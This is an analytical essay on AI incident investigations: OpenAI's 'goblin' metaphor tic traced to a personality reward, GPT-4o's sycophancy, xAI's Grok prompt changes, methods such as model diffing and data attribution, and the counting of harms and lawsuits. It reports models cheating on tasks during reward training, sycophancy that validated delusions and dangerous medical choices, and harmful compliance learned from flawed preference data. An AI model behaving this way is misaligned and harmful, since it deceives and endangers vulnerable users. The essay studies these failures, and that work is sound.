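The goblin metaphors began as a much less serious problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and researchers were checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI thought a single "little goblin" in a metaphor could be charming, and did not find the increase especially alarming.

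The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI ran a second analysis. This one found that the words were concentrated in answers to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT.

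Part of the explanation was in the system prompt for Nerdy, which told the model to be playful with language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. But mentions of goblins and gremlins also seemed to be growing from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. Its researchers used Codex, the company's programming agent, to examine answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning. They compared how each reward signal had scored answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

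OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. At least 21 datasets are needed to produce 76.2%, with higher scores for creatures in 16 of them. If the signal were equally likely to score creatures higher or lower, and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would favor creatures by chance about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to occur by chance, but it would be weaker evidence if the datasets were similar to one another.

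The size of the difference in reward may matter less than one would expect. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which a model picked up a trait, such as a preference for one animal over another, from the scores given by a judge model with that trait. The researchers split the reward into a part that two different judges agreed on and a part that reflected the difference between them. The second part made up only a few percent of the variation in the reward, but removing it stopped the model from picking up the trait. By analogy, a slight but consistent preference for goblins in the reward might be enough to teach a model to use goblin metaphors.

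OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers fell. If former Nerdy users then saw them as often as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. For later training, the company removed the reward signal that favored creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did even without that personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that people had already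 found this instruction, which appeared twice, in code that OpenAI put online earlier that week. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

### How the goblins spread beyond one personality

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. To find out why, researchers tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the model had learned the habit with the Nerdy prompt and carried it into other settings.

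It also described a loop that could make this worse. Playful answers earn higher rewards, and some of them mention goblins, so the model starts to mention goblins more often. OpenAI then uses some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which reinforces the habit independently of the reward. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Researchers also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same tic, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

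The parallel rise fits OpenAI's explanation, but anything that made goblins more common everywhere would produce the same pattern. OpenAI could test this by training two copies of a model on identical data, one without the Nerdy reward, and comparing how often they mention goblins under the ordinary prompt. It reports no such experiment. Removing the reward and filtering the data at the same time was a sensible fix, but it would not show how much the reward and the data had each contributed.

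In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on this kind of spread, partly because of the goblin case. They trained copies of two small models to each show one of four habits, including sycophancy and mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. This gave 120 trained models, which they then tested under other prompts.

Some habits stayed confined to the prompt used to train them, while others appeared under almost every prompt. The goblin habit, for example, spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal state from its default. The further a prompt moved it, the more the habit tended to stay confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Their explanation is that training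 with a prompt close to the default alters the personality that all the other prompts share.

The Nerdy prompt describes a helpful AI mentor, so it may be fairly close to ChatGPT's default. If so, its habits would be likely to spread, but only OpenAI could measure how close the two are. The experiments also differ from OpenAI's case because the 120 models learned from examples instead of rewards. In a separate experiment with rewards, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's behavior under a reference prompt. Without the penalty, the model learned to cheat on its tasks 42 to 55% of the time. With it, the model cheated at most 0.2% of the time under every prompt they tested, and it still became more accurate.

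### Why a word was easier to trace than flattery

OpenAI's goblin investigation provides much more evidence than its postmortem on GPT-4o:

| Evidence | GPT-4o's sycophancy | Goblin metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| How common the behavior was | No figures | Word counts before and after a release |
| Where it was concentrated | Not reported | Answers with the Nerdy personality |
| Which reward favored it | User feedback, on general grounds | The Nerdy reward, from a comparison of scores |
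| Search of the training data | Not reported | Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data |
| Retraining without one suspected cause | Not reported | Not reported |

The difference is partly due to time. OpenAI had days to explain GPT-4o's behavior and months to explain the goblin metaphors, which put nobody in danger. The metaphors were also easier for investigators to look for.

A computer can count a word in every answer with almost no mistakes, but detecting flattery requires a judge, and even a good judge's errors obscure small changes. Suppose a habit rises from 0.1% of answers to 0.275%, an increase of 175%. If the habit is using a particular word, a word search would find the full increase. But if it is flattery, and the judge recognizes 90% of flattering answers and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, the judge would flag 5.09% of answers before the change and 5.23% after it, an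 increase of only about 3%.

Goblin metaphors are also easier to isolate than flattery. Two explanations of the same bug can be equally good except that one mentions a goblin, so a consistent difference in their scores is suspicious. A flattering answer may also be warmer, longer or more encouraging than an honest one, and there may be good reasons to reward those qualities. An investigator who finds that flattering answers score higher still has to work out which quality raised the scores.

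The Nerdy personality also gave OpenAI's investigators a comparison group. It produced 2.5% of responses, and those responses mentioned goblins 78 times as often as the rest. GPT-4o's new flattery came with an update to the default model for everyone, so OpenAI had no similar group. It could compare the updated model with the previous version, but that could not show which of the update's several changes was responsible.

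Finally, developers can search training data for "goblin", but data that teaches sycophancy may contain no sycophancy. Blank and colleagues examined the preference data that had raised OLMo 3's sycophancy from 12% to 32%. Each of its roughly 260,000 pairs had a preferred and a rejected answer. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the preferred answer in those pairs never gave in to a false objection. A language model that graded all the pairs found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones, so the data did not visibly reward agreement.

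The sycophancy seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the data, a large model had written every preferred answer and a small model every rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training made OLMo 3 more like the large model and less like the small one, and so more sycophantic, even though the answers themselves did not show sycophancy. Swapping the labels in this half, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, reduced OLMo 3's sycophancy to 0.6%.

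An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the goblins are the paperclips*, argues that people noticed this case only because the side effect was a single, searchable noun. It suggests that most side effects of rewards will be subtler, such as a shift in how a model frames ambiguous questions, and infers that these are probably much more common than the known cases. This is plausible, but there is no count of unnoticed effects to confirm it.

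### Comparing two versions of a model

Researchers have developed several methods for finding what training changed in a model and which data caused the change. One is model diffing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, defines as identifying differences between the features of two versions of a model. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognizable. OpenAI had both the March and April versions of GPT-4o, so it could have used model diffing.

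A simple form of model diffing needs no access to the inside of a model. Another language model compares the answers of the two versions and describes how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved form of this method did about as well as one that analyzed internal features. The method is especially useful to developers because they don't have to decide in advance what to look for. A general comparison of the April update to GPT-4o with the previous version might well have mentioned flattery.

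*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to each possible next word. The method runs both versions on the same text, finds the words whose probability has risen most at each point, and counts which words recur. This can reveal a change even when the text is unrelated to it. In principle, "goblin" could rise on such a list before many users had seen the metaphors. Flattery would be harder to recognize because it might appear only as a slightly higher probability for many ordinary words of praise.

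Most tests of model diffing use models that researchers have trained to do one peculiar thing. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on ten such models with 1 to 9 billion weights, including some that had learned false facts. The method reliably found the internal features responsible. But such narrow training may be unusually easy to detect, as the title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests. The April update to GPT-4o combined many changes, and a method that can find one implanted fact might return hundreds of differences between the two versions, most of them intended.

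The results are also hard to compare. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers have tested one method by how often it detects a hidden trigger and another by how well an AI agent can describe what a model learned, so a developer can't use those results to rank the two. Methods that look for features also assume that a change will appear as a new feature. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that some differences, such as when a model uses an ability it already has, may not appear that way.

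### Measuring a personality trait inside a model

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives an example for sycophancy. One prompt describes a man called Alex who abandons every opinion as soon as he senses disagreement, and another describes an Alex who is proud of his intellectual honesty. Researchers then ask the model the same questions about both, such as what Alex would say to a friend who asks whether his business idea is brilliant. The vector is the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two cases.

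Developers can use the vector to monitor a model for changes in the trait or to screen data before training on it. They can also add the vector to the model's activity during fine-tuning, so the model can fit the data without changing its own weights in that direction. When they remove the vector afterward, less of the trait should remain.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* uses a related method to find which training data had the most to do with sycophancy. The researchers built their vector from multiple-choice questions in which one answer agreed with the user's stated opinion. For two of the three models, the average supervised fine-tuning example was about as sycophantic by this measure as the average preference example. But the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets all came from fine-tuning.

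The researchers acknowledge that a high score does not prove that a dataset made the model sycophantic. Many of the highest-scoring examples contained cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the vector may partly measure friendliness. Adding the vector raised SmolLM3's sycophancy from 23 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale but barely changed OLMo 3's. Blank and colleagues cite earlier research that found separate directions for agreement and flattery inside a model, so a vector built from agreement could miss the extravagant praise GPT-4o became known for.

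### Tracing a behavior to particular training data

Data attribution is an attempt to identify the training examples that caused a behavior. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) describe a method and test it by retraining. They studied OLMo 2, which refused harmful requests but had learned during preference training to sometimes comply if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

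The researchers first compared the model's internal activity for a harmful answer and for a refusal, which gave them a direction for the change in behavior. They then did the same for the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,341 pairs in the training data. They treated a pair as a possible cause if its direction closely matched that of the behavior change. Many of the closest matches were mistakes in the data, where the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

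To check, they removed the 30,000 most suspicious pairs and trained the model again. The rate of harmful answers fell 63%, from 7.6% to 2.9%. Removing 30,000 random pairs reduced it only to 6.7%. When they kept the suspicious pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell 78%. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $500 for having a language model grade it.

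Xiao and Aranguri removed a suspected cause and observed the effect, a kind of evidence that both of OpenAI's investigations lack. They could do this because OLMo 2's developers had published the training data and the intermediate versions of the model. Each test required repeating the preference training, so the researchers examined only one behavior in one family of models.

Blank and colleagues later tried the same method on OLMo 3's sycophancy, but it failed. Removing as many as 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs and retraining the model hardly changed its sycophancy. The cause was apparently spread throughout the data rather than confined to a particular subset. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than 30% of the dataset, were enough to produce the full effect. Blank and colleagues instead recommend that developers take the preferred and rejected answers in each pair from models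 that are about equally sycophantic.

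## What postmortems say about decisions and responsibility

Tracing a fault to a reward signal or a line in a prompt explains what made a chatbot misbehave, but not why the company approved the change or why nobody stopped it. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Nancy Leveson (2026), an MIT engineer who studies accidents, distinguishes the events that lead directly to a loss, the conditions that allow those events, and the systemic factors behind the conditions, such as overconfidence or pressure to produce.

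Leveson's earlier book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), makes a similar division for the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. A crew member had not closed the doors, and the officer who was supposed to check had gone back to the wheelhouse too early. The tide was high, the loading ramp was badly designed for the harbor, and the officer wanted to stay on schedule. The owner was competing on speed, and its managers pressed the crew to keep to the timetable. An investigator could correctly blame the open doors without addressing that pressure.

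### OpenAI's decision to launch

OpenAI's postmortem on GPT-4o covers the launch decision as well as the technical trigger. The company wrote that it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call". OpenAI also conceded that it had reviewed general behavior less rigorously than the safety risks it already tracked, and that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

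Throughout this account, OpenAI says "we" made the decision. It does not explain who that was, who could have blocked the decision, or whether the testers had a chance to argue their case. Leaving out names is consistent with the rule against blame, but a company can describe roles without naming people, such as whether the head of a product may overrule the team that tests its tone. Readers need to know this to judge whether the next warning will have more effect.

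Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation of November 2025. He had worked at Dropbox and Instacart before joining OpenAI in 2022 to help develop products that would make money. In early 2023, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley said this was controversial because OpenAI had until then cared mainly about whether its demonstrations impressed people, and some colleagues asked why usage should matter. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. The candidate known as HH did well on this measure, and "performance metrics won out over vibes" despite objections to HH from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone.

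Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not identify the person who overruled that team. Turley's role in the update doesn't establish that he made the final decision, or made it alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the investigation found that management approved the release to prioritize engagement. The original article supports the narrower claim that return rates counted in HH's favor, but it quotes nobody who says that OpenAI launched HH to make people come back more often.

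A company can treat a return rate as evidence that its product is useful or as a number to increase. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that OpenAI tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". But someone who returns for praise counts the same as someone who returns for help. OpenAI and MIT researchers had already run a monthlong study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their difficulties may have led to the heavy use, but the finding makes a rising return rate ambiguous.

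OpenAI's postmortem includes "usage patterns" in a general list of what A/B tests measure, but its explanation of the decision mentions only that the users who tried the model liked it, which most readers would take to mean ratings. It does not mention how important users' daily returns were inside the company. As corrective actions, OpenAI promised better tests, more weight for testers' judgments and clearer announcements, but it did not discuss how much growth should count in a launch decision.

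OpenAI also says in the postmortem that it did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle". On the day of the release, though, Altman wrote on X that the update improved "both intelligence and personality", so the company thought a change in personality was part of the update.

### xAI's unauthorized employee

After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. The company said its review process "was circumvented in this incident", Bloomberg Law reports. xAI did not name the person responsible. Platformer notes that the company had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before publishing this explanation.

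xAI's explanation was not blameless, although it named no one. The company attributed the incident to a violation of its policies and "core values" rather than asking why the change had seemed sensible to the person who made it. In February, its blame had been more personal: it attributed the instruction protecting Musk and Trump to "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

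xAI did not give an accountable explanation either, because it left out how one person could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions at 3:15 in the morning. The software may have let any employee publish a new prompt without a second person's approval, a colleague may have approved the change without reading it, or someone senior may have had permission to skip the review. Each possibility calls for a different fix. xAI promised measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", which implies that at least one of them previously could. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* describes the additional checks in the review process as "unspecified".

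Publishing the name of the person who made the edit would have exposed them to public anger without telling readers anything about the review process. Their level of authority would have been more useful, since a rule that stops a junior engineer may not stop an executive. It might also have reduced speculation. Platformer pointed out that Musk often shares claims about disproportionate violence against white South Africans and had done so again after the incident. This is not evidence that he was involved in the edit, but xAI's silence left readers to guess who made it.

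According to the same article, xAI also blamed the unauthorized change for Grok's later skepticism about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. As discussed earlier, an approved instruction not to defer to mainstream authority may have contributed to that reply. If so, blaming the employee would have given xAI a reason not to examine wording it had approved itself.

In *The Field Guide*, his handbook on human error, Sidney Dekker warns against the "bad apple theory," the belief that an organization can solve its problem by getting rid of a few unreliable people. xAI's experience fits the warning. Three months after the company blamed an employee for changing Grok's prompt without approval in February, someone again made an unapproved change.

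### Whether July was a regression or an intended direction

xAI's explanation of the July antisemitic posts covers 16 hours, during which a code update had restored old instructions. The New York Times analysis of Grok's prompts covers a longer period and describes a series of deliberate changes, several of which followed complaints by Musk.

When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", one of his own concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). In June, Grok wrote that violence by right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and again promised a fix, The Decoder reports. With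 the July 6 prompt, Grok's answer to the Times associated the left with more violent incidents.

By July 11, more than half of Grok's answers to 41 questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage from the Times in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Suppose that 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each of these 35 shifts were equally likely to go in either direction, 21 or more would go right about 16% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of an overall push to the right. The repeated sequence of a complaint from Musk, a promised fix and a changed answer is much stronger evidence of intent, although the shifts to the left suggest that xAI could not steer Grok very precisely.

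Users noticed Grok's rightward tilt before xAI had apologized. On the morning of July 8, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the new instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased. The changes continued after the antisemitic posts. On July 8, Grok told the Times that there were "potentially infinite" genders. Under the July 11 prompt, which instructed it not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

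Whether Grok's behavior in July was a regression depends on the standard. xAI says Grok is committed to political neutrality and to being "maximally truth-seeking". Praising Hitler was clearly a regression by that standard, and some of the deliberate changes may have been too. Musk's complaints that Grok was too "woke" imply a different standard, by which moving its answers to the right was an improvement and only the extreme result was a failure.

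The evidence best supports the view that xAI intended the direction of Grok's behavior but not how far it went. Nothing suggests that xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and the company says the old instructions returned by accident. But someone at xAI had written the old line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, and it encourages the same kind of behavior as the line on politically incorrect claims that xAI added in July and restored on July 15. Removing only the old instructions would have returned Grok to its state on the evening of July 7, when xAI was already steering it in that direction. Even an accurate account of the 16 hours would therefore leave out the decision to steer Grok that way.

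### The argument against a single root cause

Safety researchers have long argued that explanations like xAI's stop too early. Richard Cook, a physician, calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong" in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He reasons that dangerous systems such as hospitals and power plants have many layers of defense, which block most individual faults. An accident therefore requires several faults at once, none of them sufficient alone, so no single fault is the cause. In Cook's view, people choose one anyway because they need something specific to blame.

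John Allspaw, a web operations engineer who writes the blog Kitchen Soap, compares looking for the root cause of a software outage to looking for the root cause of a success in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012). Nobody expects a single reason why a website worked all day. In *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), he criticizes the common method of asking "why?" five times. Each answer determines the next question, so the investigator follows one chain of events, ignores the others, and often stops at a person who made a mistake. Allspaw prefers to ask the people involved how they did their work, what they noticed, and what they expected to happen.

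Allspaw quotes Dekker's claim that investigators construct causes rather than find them. Investigators have to decide how far back to go, and Allspaw reproduces a passage in which Leveson lists reasons for stopping. They may reach an event of a familiar type or the first one that somebody can correct, or they may run out of information. They may also stop at a cause that is "politically acceptable", because going further would embarrass the organization.

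Leveson's main example is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The immediate mistake was that someone left out a disk that should have kept water away from the chemicals while workers washed out pipes. Leveson considers the maintenance worker a minor and "somewhat irrelevant" figure. The plant had been losing money, and managers had cut staff and training. Several safety devices, including the refrigeration unit and the flare tower, were out of operation at once. A similar but less harmful leak had occurred a year earlier, and the company had not corrected its underlying causes. She quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that if a safety measure had prevented the immediate mistake in such a case, something else would probably have triggered the accident later.

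Rasmussen's argument implies that better testing can reduce risk more than eliminating one kind of change, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that poor testing lets any of ten kinds of change cause a serious failure, and that each kind independently has a 10% chance of doing so in a year. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Eliminating one kind of change reduces it to about 61%. Adding a test that catches four out of five failures of every kind instead cuts the chance for each kind to 2%, and the chance of at least one failure to about 18%.

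Leveson (2026) points out that software rarely breaks the way a valve does, and more often causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe. This applies particularly well to GPT-4o, because OpenAI's training program rewarded answers that users liked and produced a model that gave them.

Cook also warns about hindsight, which makes a warning look clearer than it was. After the rollback, the testers' sense that the April update felt off seemed decisive. Before the launch, its value depended on how often they said the same about good updates. Suppose that 5% of updates are seriously flawed, and that testers call 80% of the flawed ones and 30% of the good ones "off". The chance that an update with this warning is flawed is

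(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 12%.

If the testers raise false alarms on only 10% of good updates, the chance is 30%. Either figure might justify a week's delay for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but the decision to launch would not be absurd. OpenAI did not publish the testers' record, and with only five major updates in a year, it may not have had enough cases to calculate one.

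### What a named trigger is good for

Bill Wilson, a root-cause investigator who replied to Allspaw's 2014 essay, objected that complexity makes causes harder to trace but does not eliminate them. He said that investigators in his field had long ago stopped treating human error as a root cause and routinely looked for several causes in the organization. Google's definition of a root cause also allows more than one. Allspaw answered that he was criticizing how most people in web engineering used root-cause analysis, and that he had not yet seen the better version there.

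Naming one trigger also has a practical defense, part of which Allspaw concedes. A single cause is easy to explain and gives engineers one thing to fix. Another reader pointed out that companies have limited time and must choose which of many causes to work on first. Cook's own theory helps explain why a quick fix can succeed. If an accident needs several conditions, removing any one of them will stop it. xAI deleted three lines of text without first needing to understand why Grok's model responded so badly to them.

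A company may be able to stop a failure without diagnosing it. OpenAI started its rollback on the same Monday that its teams gathered in what the Times calls an impromptu war room to find out what had gone wrong. It only needed to know that the behavior had followed a recent update. Identifying the trigger is useful later, when engineers want to keep the good parts of an update or avoid repeating the same change. The critics' objection is strongest when a company stops investigating once it has found the trigger.

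OpenAI's account of GPT-4o does fairly well by the critics' standard. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the war room teams traced the problem to a single cause, training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. The postmortem instead describes several changes that may have combined, along with missing tests, misleading A/B results and a mistaken decision. A good sycophancy test or a rule that testers could block a launch might have prevented the release even with the same reward signal.

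xAI's accounts do worse, especially when read together. The company gave a different trigger each time: an employee who had not absorbed its culture, a change that circumvented review, and a code update that restored old instructions. In all three cases, harmful or biased instructions reached the public version of Grok, and xAI described no test of their effects that stood in the way. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, which teach Leveson's method of investigation, call this pattern a sophisticated game of "whack a mole". An organization fixes each symptom but leaves the process that produces them, and so has the same accident repeatedly. A mandatory test of every new set of instructions, however it arrived, would have addressed all three triggers.

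OpenAI examined its process more thoroughly but did not examine the commercial pressure around it. That pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

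## Measuring the harm: why duration and error counts are not enough

An outage report usually gives the size of the failure. In Google's Shakespeare example, the service was down for 66 minutes and lost an estimated 1.21 billion searches. Anthropic reported that a routing bug affected 16% of one model's requests in the worst hour. Such figures measure severity reasonably well because one lost search does about as much harm as another, and the damage mostly stops when the service returns. When a chatbot encourages someone's delusion, one conversation can do far more harm than another, and the harm can continue after the developer fixes the chatbot.

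### What OpenAI and xAI counted

OpenAI's accounts of the April 2025 update give the dates of the release, the prompt change and the start of the rollback, and put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's behavior raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior, but it did not report how many conversations had encouraged such problems or how many people were harmed. xAI gave the hour when Grok's July failure began and said it lasted 16 hours, but the published excerpts of its apology contain no count of hateful posts.

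OpenAI had a partial excuse, since it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. It could still have had reviewers grade a random sample from that weekend and another from the week before. Both samples are necessary, because some people would have come to harm with the old model too. If N people used the new version, and the share harmed was h₁ with the new version and h₀ with the old one, the harm due to the update is

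N × (h₁ − h₀).

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and that the old model harms 0.001% of them in a week while the new one harms 0.0015%. The update then harms 2,500 more people a week, but an error count would not show this because every request succeeded. After a rollback, the old model would still harm 5,000 people a week. An incident report leaves them out because it counts only the harm added by the update.

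### Crises during conversations with ChatGPT

The best-known count of injuries comes from the New York Times, which found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Nine went to the hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

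The Times established that these crises occurred during the conversations, and the chatbot's replies make it plausible that it worsened some of them. The reporting doesn't show that these people would otherwise have been well. The number of cases is a minimum, because reporters can only count people they hear about, and it can't be turned into a rate without knowing the total number of conversations.

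Evidence from the weekend of the update consists mostly of individual replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former chief technologists of US government agencies, lists several. One user reported that after an hour of conversation, the model began insisting he was a messenger from God. Another reply allegedly supported plans to commit terrorism. These replies were unacceptable, but a dangerous answer harms nobody if the user is only testing the model. Counting bad answers would therefore include cases where nobody was hurt and miss people who followed the advice but never posted it.

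### Cases before and after the April update

If the update were the main source of harm, cases should cluster between April 24, when its release began, and April 29, when OpenAI was completing the rollback. The cases with published dates mostly fall elsewhere:

| Case | Date | Relation to April 24–29, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strange emails to Altman and other OpenAI leaders | March 2025 | Before |
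| Death of Adam Raine, 16 | April 11, 2025 | 13 days before |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother and suicide | August 2025 | More than three months after |
| Death of Bowen Wan, 31 | February 12, 2026 | More than nine months after |
| Death of Mathias Habib, 15 | April 22, 2026 | Almost a year after |

Adam Raine's case is the most informative about the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. He died on April 11, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing his parents. OpenAI had not yet released the update, so he could have received it only as one of the few users in the A/B test, and even that could not explain the March conversations. If ChatGPT contributed to his death, as his parents allege, the cause was almost certainly something GPT-4o was already doing before the update.

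The later dates are harder to interpret. Someone who developed a delusion on April 26 might not need treatment until August, so a late injury does not rule out the update as the cause. But Bowen Wan's parents describe behavior much like that in an April screenshot where ChatGPT appeared to praise someone for stopping their medication. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports their allegation that GPT-4o gave their daughter a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medication and discouraged her from telling her doctors. If the parents are right, the restored model could still make the same kind of mistake nine months later. Wan died the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT.

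Mathias Habib's case suggests that the problem may not be confined to GPT-4o. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's account that the troubling conversations began in January 2026, when he asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, and that on March 30 he asked it directly about ending his life. By then, ChatGPT no longer offered GPT-4o to ordinary users. The family says that a police investigation identified long, personalized philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. Such a finding would carry more weight than an allegation, but the public account of it comes from the family.

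These dates are evidence that the harm, if ChatGPT caused it, came from a lasting trait rather than one bad release. OpenAI lent this view some support in August 2025 when it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a weakness that does not depend on the April update.

But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have some who become psychotic or suicidal in any month, whatever it tells them. We would therefore expect cases spread over many months whether the chatbot has a harmful trait or is harmless but very widely used. The dates alone can't distinguish the two, though the transcripts help in individual cases.

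Nor can the Times count show that the update was no worse than the versions around it. If 50 cases were spread evenly over the eight months from March to early November, about one would fall within any five-day period:

50 × 5 / 240 ≈ 1.04.

An update that tripled the risk would produce about three cases, but three or more would occur about 9% of the time even at the ordinary risk. The April update could therefore have been several times as dangerous as its predecessor without the difference being clear from the known cases.

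### The lawsuits and what courts have decided

Adam Raine's parents filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, so they are challenging the design of the product as a whole. Their lawyers' petition to combine the cases lists "heightened sycophancy", persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and round-the-clock availability as features that made people dependent.

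The same petition asserts that the first eight cases concern the same version of ChatGPT and involve harms "in or after April 2025". An engineer would separate the weeks before, during and after the update. That distinction is very important for anyone using the lawsuits to judge the April incident, though it may not matter for a claim that GPT-4o was defective throughout.

In February 2026, a judge grouped 12 cases into one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and recommended San Francisco as its site. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) states that the cases are complex and suitable for coordination, and paused them until a new judge took charge. It does not decide whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

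The number of suits then grew quickly, and many of the new ones had little to do with flattery:

- On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe. Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and cite sycophancy as evidence that it was trying to build dependency.
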